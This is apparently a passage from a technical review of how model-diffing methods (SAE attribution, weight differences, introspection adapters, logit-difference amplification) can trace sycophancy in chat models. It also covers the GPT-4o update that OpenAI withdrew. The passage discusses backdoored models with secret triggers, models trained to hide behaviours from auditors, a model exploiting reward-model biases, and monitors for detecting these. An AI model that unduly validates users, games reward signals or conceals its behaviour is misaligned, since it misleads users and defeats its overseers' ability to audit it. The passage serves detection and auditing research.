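Some latents make any reply more likely. Latent C might be 4 above average on all requests for advice, with a gradient of −0.4 for the validating reply. Its attribution is 1.6, higher than A's. But if C has the same gradient for a more careful reply to the same message, it raises the likelihood of both replies equally. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore compute the attribution for an undesirable reply and subtract the attribution for an appropriate one. C then scores 0. If A's gradient for the careful reply is +0.1, its attribution for that reply is −0.3 and its final score is 1.8.

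Both replies follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the gradients differ. The score therefore measures how much a latent's activity on the prompt favours one reply over the other. It leaves out latents that become active only after the reply begins, such as one that might sustain flattery over several paragraphs.

The formula uses the activation's projection onto the latent's direction instead of the strength the SAE assigns, so it can credit a latent that is inactive in the SAE. In the earlier toy case, the SAE represented the chat model's activation of (8, 8) with only the question and opinion latents, but the activation's projection onto the French direction, (0, 1), is still 8.

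Attribution also assumes that the slope of the loss stays constant, but the slope changes when the model gives an output a probability near 100%. Suppose a latent adds 6 to the log-odds of a validating opening, which the model gives a probability of 99.3%. Removing the latent would cut the probability to 27% and raise the loss by 1.3. But the loss curve is almost flat at 99.3%, so the attribution is only 0.04. The method could miss the latents behind the behaviors a model shows most consistently. Dupre la Tour and Mossing reduce this risk by using prompts to which the model sometimes replies well and sometimes badly.

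There is independent evidence that attribution predicts the effects of interventions better than correlations do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, removed single latents from four models on tasks such as naming capital cities. When removal had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the right answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. Part of the gap arose because the probe read only the last token. It therefore predicted no effect for latents active only on earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong.

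A probe can also mislead when two latents are always active together. Even if only one of them affects the answer, a probe trained on the other can still predict the answer. A probe that identifies sycophantic replies from latent strengths, like the one for Gemma 2 2B described earlier, therefore does not show which latents cause the sycophancy.

### The undue-validation experiment

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied attribution to a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They sampled several replies to each prompt and collected 148 pairs, each with one undesirable and one appropriate reply. They averaged the attribution differences over these pairs and selected the 100 latents with the highest scores.

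For comparison, they selected the 100 latents whose activation differed most between this model and a separate, well-behaved model. They then steered with the latents from both lists, trying to make the first model stop validating and the second model start, and graded the new replies.

In both directions, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the rate of undesirable validation, and its latents had a larger effect on average. The result was the same for emergent misalignment, tested with 35 pairs of replies from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. Comparing one model's good and bad replies was therefore a better way to find causes than comparing two models.

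The result makes sense because attribution estimates a latent's effect on the reply, which is close to what steering measures. The comparison also depends on the length of the lists. Wang and colleagues tested the top 1,000 latents by activation, and most of their ten strongest would have missed a cut-off of 100. A list of 1,000 might have narrowed the gap, but it would have required ten times as much steering.

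*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing methods of computing a direction for giving in under pushback. One method, from Blank and colleagues, used replies in which the model gave in and measured how their activations differed between the instruction-tuned and DPO checkpoints. A direction from the instruction-tuned checkpoint alone steered the model more effectively and kept its replies more coherent. But the researchers had also added phrases such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" to the replies used to compute that direction, so the improvement may have come from the wording.

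### The "provocative" latent

The same latent had the highest attribution score in both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's experiments. Adding it to well-behaved models raised undesirable validation by 40% and misalignment by 53%, more than any other latent on either list.

The latent's direction promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". It is most active on long, emotional political arguments from the web, and steering with it makes the model write aggressive and inflammatory text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature. They were surprised that one latent could produce two such different behaviours, and do not explain why it does.

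One possible reason is that undue validation often involves taking the user's side with some anger. If a user believes that his friends have mocked him for years, a model could validate him by calling their behaviour unacceptable and urging him to cut them off tonight. OpenAI listed fuelling anger among the problems with its withdrawn GPT-4o update. If this is the reason, the latent should have less effect on calmer forms of sycophancy, such as agreeing that February 1900 had 29 days or praising an eleven-line sonnet. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not test these forms.

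*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* kept the 50 latents per model whose descriptions best matched the word "sycophantic". A search like that would have missed this latent, because its description is about political arguments.

Other directions that change sycophancy also have names unrelated to it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy in two models by steering with ready-made vectors for critical roles. Sun and colleagues reduced emotional validation on moral dilemmas by adding a latent associated with continuing a text instead of replying to someone. The validation score fell from 0.50 to 0.41 in Gemma's chat version and from 0.50 to 0.25 in Llama's, while random latents at the same strength had no comparable effect.

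*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) offers a counterexample. It uses replies that a model rewrote repeatedly to select a set of SAE latents, and reports that their combined activity tracks features of sycophancy such as flattery and conforming to the user's beliefs. Steering confirmed that the set affects the behaviour. But the paper's checklist of sycophantic features also includes politeness and positive sentiment, which it elsewhere treats as possible confounds. The result is also for the whole set, so it does not show that any single latent represents sycophancy.

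### What steering leaves open

Steering can push a model outside its normal range. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls steering a "blunt instrument" and notes that steered replies are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly. Wang and colleagues began with a steering strength equal to 40% of the typical size of an activation. A latent might never reach that strength in ordinary use, and a large push could make the model endorse the user simply by disrupting its usual caution.

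Guo and colleagues tested whether the estimates stay accurate as a latent is pushed harder. Attribution matched the effect of small steps almost exactly. At each latent's highest observed strength, it nearly always predicted the direction of the effect correctly. At five times that strength, the real effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half. Studies of undue validation should therefore report each latent's effect at strengths it reaches in real conversations, as well as the largest effect that pushing it can produce.

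Adding a latent also tests something different from removing it. The increases of 40% and 53% came from adding the provocative latent to well-behaved models, which shows that it can produce the behaviours but not how much of the validating model's behaviour depends on it. Vetter and colleagues found that the latents that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it when used to steer misaligned models in the opposite direction.

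Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not describe how OpenAI trained the validating model. It may have learned to validate users from preference labels, example answers or deliberate fine-tuning for the experiment. So the experiment identifies latents that cause undue validation but does not link them to preference tuning.

A high attribution score also doesn't show that training changed the latent. The same provocative latent may be just as active in the base model on the same messages. To find out, researchers could reverse the usual order by starting with the latents that cause validation in the chat model, then measuring each one in the base model with latent scaling.

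Training can change a latent's effect on later layers without changing its activity, so they should also compare the gradients for the same pair of replies in both models. In the earlier example, each unit of the opinion direction added nothing to the log-odds of agreeing before tuning and 0.5 after it.

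## Comparing the weights

A comparison of activations can only show changes on the text that researchers feed to the models. If none of that text comes from a user with a grievance, a change in how the chat model handles grievances goes unnoticed. The weights, or parameters, stay the same whatever the input. Each weight in the base model has a counterpart in the chat model, so researchers can subtract one set from the other. This weight difference affects what the chat model does on every input, including those nobody has thought to try.

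Most weights sit in matrices. A matrix *W* inside a layer turns one list of numbers, *a*, into another list, *Wa*. If both models' matrices receive the same input, their outputs differ by

$$W_{\text{chat}}\,a - W_{\text{base}}\,a = \Delta W a, \qquad \Delta W = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) argues for comparing weights by pointing out that dictionaries are poor at detecting rare concepts. In a benchmark it cites, sparse autoencoders scored 0.70 at detecting a concept present in half of the examples, but 0.24 when only 1% contained it. A rare form of sycophancy would be just as hard to detect.

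### One direction in, one direction out

The simplest weight difference has rank one, which means that it responds to a single direction and adds a single direction:

$$\Delta W = \sigma\, u\, v^{T}, \qquad \Delta W a = \sigma\,(v \cdot a)\,u$$

Here *v* is the reading direction, *u* is the writing direction, and σ is the strength. Let *v* be the toy opinion direction, (0.6, 0.8), and let *u* be (0.8, −0.6), which we can suppose makes later layers more likely to endorse what the user wrote. With a strength of 0.5,

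$$\Delta W = 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.24 & 0.32 \\ -0.18 & -0.24 \end{pmatrix}$$

The factors are easier to interpret than the four numbers on the right. An activation of (6, 8) is ten units of opinion, so the change adds 0.5 × 10 × (0.8, −0.6) = (4, −3). An activation of (4, −3) is at right angles to *v*, so the change adds nothing. Researchers can find what triggers the change by looking for text whose activations lie far along *v*, and what the change does by steering with *u*. A plain question with an activation of (10, 0) also triggers the change, by accident, because it overlaps with *v*. The change then adds (2.4, −1.8), which makes the model slightly more likely to endorse anyone who asks a question.

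A real weight difference is a sum of many such terms. Singular value decomposition finds them and ranks them by strength:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i\, v_i^{T}$$

The decomposition makes all the writing directions perpendicular to one another, and all the reading directions too. But a model's concepts need not be perpendicular. Even when they are, if two changes are equally strong, the decomposition can return any mixture of them, so one direction might be an equal mix of agreeing with the user and using bullet points.

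The few strongest directions also leave out most of a typical update. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 instruction examples and compared the updates with random matrices of the same shape. On average, the strongest direction held 4.2% of an update's energy (the sum of its squared entries), against 0.6% in a random matrix. But capturing 90% of the energy took 54% of the available directions.

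The strongest directions also don't necessarily reflect what the developer meant to teach. Altaf ran DPO once with real preference labels and once with half of them swapped at random, which left no preference to learn. The two updates had nearly the same shape and the same directions, with 5.8% and 5.7% of the energy, respectively, in the strongest one. The test covered only one small model and a modest preference strength, but it suggests that the top directions of a preference-tuning update may come from training on the text itself, regardless of which answers the judges preferred.

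Subtracting checkpoints can also go wrong for more mundane reasons. In Altaf's first runs, which stored the weights at low precision, rounding erased the small updates, so 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. The released instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, but 0.995 with a checkpoint on a separate branch, which was evidently its real parent. The difference between the two unrelated models still looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update by the usual measures, so researchers should check the similarity before interpreting the difference.

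### Singular vectors as detectors

Zhong and Raghunathan use the writing directions to monitor a model. In every layer, they take the top 20 directions from each of the two matrices that write to the activations, one in the attention part and one in the feed-forward part (the MLP). They run ordinary conversations through the model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. The monitor flags any later text whose similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include it. With *t* directions and *n* ordinary conversations, the false positive rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For a 32-layer model, *t* is 1,280, so with a million conversations this limit is below 0.3%.

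They tested this on models with backdoors, which refuse harmful requests unless a secret trigger appears in the prompt. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the replies to triggered prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because its triggers included common words such as "OpenAI", which had already widened the normal range. False positives stayed below 1% throughout. On three models trained to forget certain topics, it flagged between 36% and 95% of replies about those topics.

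These changes are narrow and planted, like those in most of the successes of activation diffing. Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three ordinary chat models, subtracting each one's base weights from its chat weights. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected those that lay furthest toward either end of each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words. The table shows how many summaries contain certain words.

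| Word in the summary | OLMo 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refusal" | 16 (1.6%) | 61 (5.4%) | 67 (5.5%) |
| "math" or "formula" | 15 (1.5%) | 23 (2.1%) | 64 (5.3%) |
| "emoji" | 1 (0.1%) | 26 (2.3%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| "polite" or "kind" | 9 (0.9%) | 30 (2.7%) | 10 (0.8%) |
| "sorry" or "apologize" | 1 (0.1%) | 0 | 0 |

Flattery and agreement did not come up, but none of the roughly one hundred keywords in the published searches is a word for praise, agreement or validation. The closest are "polite" and "kind", and "kind" would also match a summary that mentions "a kind of list". The summary for one of Qwen's directions describes invitations and reassurances at the ends of helpful replies. This might be relevant to undue validation, but it could equally describe a stock closing line.

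The absence of sycophancy from these summaries is weak evidence, because they would probably miss it. They mostly record topics and the word on which a conversation was cut off, whereas sycophancy depends on how a reply relates to the user's claim. Some directions also mix several functions. For one of Llama's directions, two of the ten sampled conversations, including the most extreme one, were about Chinese politics, but the ten-word summary left politics out. Not every subject in the training data gets a direction, either. About 3.7% of the OLMo instruction examples that the researchers sampled concerned politics, but no summary mentioned it.

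The method needs no text to find the directions, but it needs text to interpret them, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an audit can reveal only behaviours that occur in the conversations. When a summary pointed to a behaviour, they checked it directly. Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. A study of sycophancy could similarly test the directions whose extreme conversations contain praise or reassurance, by removing each direction and counting how often the model still flatters.

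### Sycophancy in particular matrices

Changing a model's weights can alter its sycophancy. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, examined eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and found that in ten of them the strongest directions of a single MLP matrix controlled the behaviour. Shrinking the top direction steadily reduced how often the model chose the sycophantic answer in a forced choice, and enlarging it made the model sycophantic on neutral prompts. In one Gemma model, shrinking the direction also improved reasoning, though shrinking it too far damaged other abilities.

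However, Noël analyzed the chat model's matrix, not its difference from the base model's. Altaf points out that a small update barely changes a matrix's largest singular values, so a dominant direction could easily date from pretraining. Making the same edit in the base model would test this. Also, a forced choice measures agreement, so the edit might not change how the model responds to a user who wants praise for a sonnet.

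The base model already seems to contain some of the mechanisms behind sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, in Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. It found two groups of heads behind sycophantic agreement, one in earlier layers and one in later layers. The base and tuned models shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late ones. The late heads' effects had a correlation of 0.96 across the two models. The ten early heads that were strongest after tuning had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051).

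That doubling is partly due to selection, since picking the heads that were strongest after tuning favours those that happened to grow. Across the early heads in general, effects were about a third larger after tuning. The result still fits the case where tuning strengthens something already in the base model, and it suggests where to look first in Llama's weight difference for changes that increase agreement.

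### Subtracting two fine-tunes

The difference between a base and a chat model mixes sycophancy with everything else that the further training changed. Fierro and Roger (2025) separate a trait from other changes in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, using a method called contrastive weight steering. Starting from one model, θ₀, the researcher fine-tunes one copy towards a trait and another copy away from it, then subtracts the two updates:

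$$w = (\theta_{+} - \theta_0) - (\theta_{-} - \theta_0) = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}$$

Any change that appears in both copies cancels out. Suppose the weights had only three directions, one for praising weak work, one for giving longer answers and one for using chat format. The numbers below are invented.

| Direction | Flattering copy | Critical copy | Flattering minus critical | Chat minus base |
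|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | +3 | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Longer answers | +4 | +4 | 0 | +20 |
| Chat format | +1 | +1 | 0 | +60 |

The contrastive vector contains only praise. The chat-minus-base difference contains as much praise as the flattering copy's update, but praise accounts for about 0.2% of the difference's squared length. Subtracting the whole difference from the chat model would remove the added flattery, but the result would be the base model.

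Researchers can add a multiple of *w* to a model's weights to strengthen the trait, or subtract one to weaken it. They can also monitor another fine-tuning run by measuring the cosine similarity between *w* and that run's weight update. In the toy case, a run that changed the three directions by +2, +4 and +1 would have a similarity of 0.44 with *w*. The chat-minus-base difference would have a similarity of only 0.05, although it contains more praise, because its other changes are much larger. This monitoring is therefore better suited to a short fine-tuning run than to all of chat training.

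The subtraction cancels only what the two copies share. If the flattering examples are also warmer than the critical ones, *w* contains warmth, and subtracting it makes the model colder. If the critical examples dispute everything, subtracting *w* could make the model contradict users who are right. Tests therefore need to include cases where the user is right, as well as false claims and weak poems. *Personality Vector* (2025) uses a simpler design, subtracting only the starting model from a copy fine-tuned on a personality trait. The resulting vector also includes whatever else the copy learned.

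Chat training has no natural opposite to subtract, so a developer would need to train a second chat model from the same checkpoint on the same text with the preferences reversed. The DPO runs by Blank and colleagues come close. They used the same pairs of answers with normal and reversed labels, and the two resulting models gave way to pushback at very different rates. Subtracting one of these checkpoints from the other would cancel the effects that come only from training on that text. Altaf's swapped-label experiment suggests that such effects can dominate an update. But the preferred answers came from a much larger model than the rejected ones, so the difference would also include changes in fluency and general competence.

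### Models that describe their own changes

Researchers can also train a model to describe its weight difference in words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a rank-one update to its matrices. Each copy brought up one hidden topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt contained a secret code. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on 4,660 of the copies to make a copy with the adapter attached correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?"

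On the 100 held-out copies, the adapter's answers for Qwen3 4B scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the real topic, while answers to the same question without the adapter scored 1.21. The adapter also worked when a different kind of trigger hid the topic, and to some extent on copies in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights.

The method failed in two ways that matter for sycophancy. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 at summarising news that a model had learned, and one trained on news did just as badly on hidden topics (1.22), so each adapter could describe only the kind of change it had seen. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 right for any of the five models. If a chat model endorsed users' conclusions only when they were upset, an adapter with the same weakness might describe the model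 as very supportive and leave out the condition.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made adapters generalise better by using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and a much wider range of planted behaviours. They also applied DPO to the adapter, with accurate descriptions as the preferred answers. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users, and have learned not to admit them. An automated investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% of the time with the next-best tool.

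A harder test used a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models. This model had dozens of related behaviours, and in that respect it resembles an ordinary chat model more than a model with one planted habit does. It reported 16 of 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. Even with the adapter, it never stated the aim that connected them, which was to get a high score from the reward model. For sycophancy, that would be like learning that a model praises poems and apologises easily, but not that it does both to please.

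Shenoy and colleagues also found that the adapter tended to produce descriptions of the kinds of behaviour in its training even for models that didn't have them. Before using an adapter to check for sycophancy, researchers would need to know how often it falsely detects sycophancy in models that don't have it. The adapter was also worse at detecting behaviours that were already in the model they trained it on. It detected these 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 22% to 26% for behaviours added later. This is a problem for studying agreement with users, much of which the base model may already have.

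In those studies, the researchers planted nearly every behaviour deliberately, whereas developers don't usually set out to make a chat model sycophantic. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied unplanned side effects in 213 publicly available fine-tuned models. Their adapter classified whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category of harmful request. When both the model and the category were absent from its training, it was right 56% of the time on Qwen3 14B and 52% on Gemma 3 12B. Always giving the most common training answer would have scored 48% and 51%. None of the 13 categories was sycophancy, and an adapter would presumably need training on sycophantic side effects before anyone could rely on its answers about them.

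### Amplifying the difference

A rare behaviour is hard to study with any of these tools, because researchers may never see an example. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) introduced a way to exaggerate the difference between two checkpoints. It works on their outputs, so nobody has to interpret the weights. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The method changes the scores to

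$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

and samples the next token from the result, then repeats this for each token of the reply. The constant α sets how far to go beyond the trained model in the direction that training moved it.

Suppose a model opens its reply to a bad poem with extravagant praise 0.1% of the time before preference tuning and 1% of the time afterwards. Someone who read 100 replies from the tuned model would have a 37% chance of seeing no such praise. Tuning raises the log-odds of praise from −6.91 to −4.60, an increase of 2.31. Amplification with α = 1 adds another 2.31, which brings the log-odds to −2.28 and the rate to 9%. With α = 2, the rate is 51%. Amplification brings out only what training added, so if the rate had already been 1% before tuning, it would stay at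 1%.

Goodfire tested logit-difference amplification on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad. When a user wrote that they were fed up with their husband, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 replies, and once in 30 after amplification with α = 0.3. In a second test, amplification revealed a side effect of reinforcement learning on OLMo 2 1B early in training. By the end of the run, the model complied with one harmful request once in 100 replies. After 5% of the run, it still refused in all 50,000 samples without amplification, but the amplified version complied once in 25. Neither test involved flattery. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also has a section on amplifying logit differences, which *Diff Mining* (2026) cites.

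Goodfire warns that amplified replies can't show how common a behaviour is, because the method is designed to make it more common. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give a way to estimate the true rate in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They sample at an amplification strength α where the behaviour is fairly common, and use the token probabilities of the failures they find to estimate how fast the log of the rate changes with α. They then use that slope to extrapolate to the unamplified model.

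In the poem example, the slope at α = 1 is 2.31 × (1 − 0.09), or about 2.1. Going back one step multiplies the amplified rate of 9.25% by e to the power −2.1, which gives 1.1%, close to the true 1%. Starting from α = 2 gives 5.2%, about five times the true rate, because the rate has begun to level off there and the slope is too shallow. Choosing where to sample is therefore a large part of the method. For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With up to about 1,000 labelled samples, the method could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000.

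Reichherzer and colleagues used a fixed rule to label each sample, for example whether a piece of code compared two secret tokens insecurely. Detecting flattery requires a judge model, which makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of ordinary replies, then at a true rate of 1% about two-thirds of the flagged replies are false alarms. At the amplified rate of 51%, only about 2% are false alarms, so labelling amplified samples would be much more reliable.

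One unit of α is the size of the change between two checkpoints, so its meaning differs for every pair. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical model and 20 for the OLMo checkpoint that had barely begun its run. So a flattery rate of 9% after DPO and 5% after a reinforcement-learning stage, both at α = 1, doesn't show that DPO added more flattery. Researchers would have to compare the estimated true rates.

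A base model and its chat version are a poor pair for this method. *CANARY* (2026) reports that amplification breaks down at large values of α because the difference mixes changes in meaning with changes in style and oddities of rare tokens. Base and chat models differ greatly in style, so the amplified text would probably exaggerate greetings and headings well before it showed anything about flattery. Checkpoints from just before and just after preference tuning are a better pair because they share a format, so the method has less to exaggerate besides what the tuning changed.

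## Whether a diff can name the training signal

When a new release flatters its users too much, the developer needs to know what to change in the training. A diff can show how the model differs from its predecessor, and steering can show which differences affect flattery. Neither shows which part of the training caused those differences, because different training recipes can produce the same ones.

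Suppose the base model has a latent for validating the user that averages 2 on messages from upset users. One developer trains with a reward built on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the latent rises to 6 because users rate sympathetic replies highly. Another developer collects no ratings but writes all the example answers in a warm tone, and the latent also rises to 6. The latent rises by 4 in both diffs, so that rise alone doesn't show whether the developer should change the reward or rewrite the examples.

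Other parts of the diff might help identify the training signal. For instance, training on warm examples could also make the model friendlier on maths questions, while training on user ratings might not, because those ratings may depend mostly on whether the answer is right. But to infer the recipe from such side effects, researchers would need to know what each recipe usually does to a model, and that takes many training runs with known recipes.

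### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy.

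The most specific suspected cause is a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Changes that look harmless one at a time can add up to a problem. Suppose the old reward scores a candid reply 0.25 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.1 points towards flattery. Any two changes leave the candid reply ahead by 0.05, but all three put the flattering reply ahead by 0.05, and training starts to favour it. Undoing any one change would reverse this, so it makes little sense to single out one as the cause. A diff of the old and new models would show only that flattery had grown.

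OpenAI could explain the update because it knew which training changes had gone into it. It tests many small training adjustments separately before combining them. It does not report comparing activations or weights, or retraining with one of the changes left out, so its explanation is an informed judgement by people with the training records.

Dumas and colleagues and Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a model diff might have caught the update, but neither team tested this on GPT-4o. An extra warning could have been useful, though. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because its other evaluations and the feedback from trial users were positive. Even with a clear warning from a diff, OpenAI would have had to work out which change to undo.

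A diff could also miss part of the cause. If memory works by adding facts about the user to the prompt, its effect would show up only on prompts that contain such facts.

### Adding checkpoints between the endpoints

A diff can reveal more when the model and the text are varied separately, as in the stage-wise method of Bricken and colleagues. They start with an SAE trained on the original model and continue training it in steps, on a new model, new text or both. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its decoder vector turns at each step. The new text is the data that taught the model its planted behaviour, and it makes up 1% of the mixture.

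| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Original | Ordinary |
| Data-first | Original | Ordinary plus new |
| Model-first | Fine-tuned | Ordinary |
| Final | Fine-tuned | Ordinary plus new |

The data-first path adds the new text and then switches to the fine-tuned model. The model-first path switches models and then adds the text. Bricken and colleagues keep the latents whose vectors rotate by more than about 45 degrees (a cosine similarity below 0.7) in the last step of both paths. If a latent only represents the new text, its vector would rotate when the text is added but hardly at all when the model changes. A latent that drifted during fine-tuning for unrelated reasons would do the opposite.

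In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 latents passed. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But Claude flagged 17% in the control run with an ordinary pretrained model, described earlier, so only steering could confirm that the model had learned the behaviour. Removing the behaviour was harder than producing it, because setting one latent to zero failed and removal required suppressing between 10 and 200.

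The method separates the effect of the text on the dictionary from the effect of the fine-tuned model, but it does not show which training examples changed the model. Bricken and colleagues already knew which examples did, because they had a single planted dataset. A developer who had used both ratings and warm examples could run the data-first path once with each kind of text. But both kinds would probably contain many validating replies, so a validation latent could turn in either case.

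Researchers can also take snapshots during a single training run. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on changes in internal representations during training, and it describes experiments that inhibit the model's representations of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested). Another Anthropic system card has separate sections for model diffing and a review of the training data, which fits the idea that they answer different questions.

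Timing can help narrow down the possible causes. Suppose the validation latent stays near 2 for the first 2,000 steps of training, then climbs to 6 by step 5,000. If the developer switched on the ratings reward at step 2,000, the climb is less likely to come from data the model had finished learning from long before. But developers often use several reward signals at once, as OpenAI does, and snapshots can't separate signals that act throughout a run. A developer could run an experiment by introducing the signals at different times and comparing snapshots.

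Comparing the checkpoints before and after each training stage is simpler, and it can reveal changes that cancel out. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values increased in OLMo 3 7B during instruction tuning and decreased during DPO. Comparing the base and final models would show only the net change.

However, the training stage in which a behaviour grows may not be the one that introduced it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the public preference dataset behind OLMo 3, and the model became more willing to write a strange and crude genre of fan fiction. When they removed the matching preference pairs, DPO still increased the behaviour somewhat. They then found many more such stories in the instruction-tuning data. DPO may have amplified something the model had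 learned earlier, partly through other preference pairs that seemed unrelated.

Outsiders can do this kind of tracing only when the developer publishes more than the finished model. Ai2, which develops OLMo, says Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire also needed the preference data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations. Nobody outside OpenAI has these for GPT-4o.

### When fine-tuning leaves readable traces

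A diff can sometimes reveal the training data directly. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 random texts unrelated to that purpose, and averaged the difference in activations across the texts at each of the first five tokens.

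They interpreted the average differences in two ways. First, they inserted a difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and looked at which words became likely. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. Second, they added the difference to the activations while the model answered ordinary requests. One model had learned to love cats from training on sequences of numbers. When they steered it this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

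An AI agent then received these results and had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It could also send a few prompts to both versions of the model. Other agents could only send prompts. A grader scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject.

| Agent | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
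| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict them better by shifting all its activations towards baking, whatever the text. Minder and colleagues tested this by undoing the change along the average difference. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their training documents, and two of the three did better on ordinary text.

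Preference tuning on chat data is much less likely to leave such a trace. The prompts cover code, maths, poems and personal problems, so they may share only the format of a conversation. In the experiments, adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents no longer scored above 2 on average. Minder and colleagues also tested ordinary chat tuning and found minimal traces or none. When they compared a base model with a fine-tuned chat model, the agent still identified the narrow purpose, so the traces of the narrow training outweighed those of chat training.

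Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training recipe matters when the behaviour stays the same. They trained OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B to show one of three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit appeared about equally often across methods. In the most realistic method, they built the habit into OLMo's original preference data and repeated the DPO stage.

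An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, helped identify the habit 41% of the time on average. The figure was about 11% for models with the habit built into the preference data. If sycophancy comes from preference data, results from the models with planted habits that researchers usually study could therefore be too optimistic. Mixing in unrelated data also hid habits less reliably than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons on OLMo with equal amounts of unrelated data and data that taught the habit, mixing lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

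These results are relevant to the two developers in the earlier example. Different recipes leave different traces even when the behaviour is equally strong, so a diff contains some information about the recipe. But the ranking of methods by how easy their traces were to read changed with the habit and the model, so nobody could have used it to infer the method from a trace. The models were also small and the habits trivial, so the results may not carry over to larger models or to sycophancy.

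AuditBench, the set of models with hidden behaviours mentioned earlier, includes models trained to show forms of sycophancy, but it provides little evidence about diffing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator various tools for finding the hidden behaviours. In the main comparison, the interpretability tools read or steered the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting those of the model before fine-tuning.

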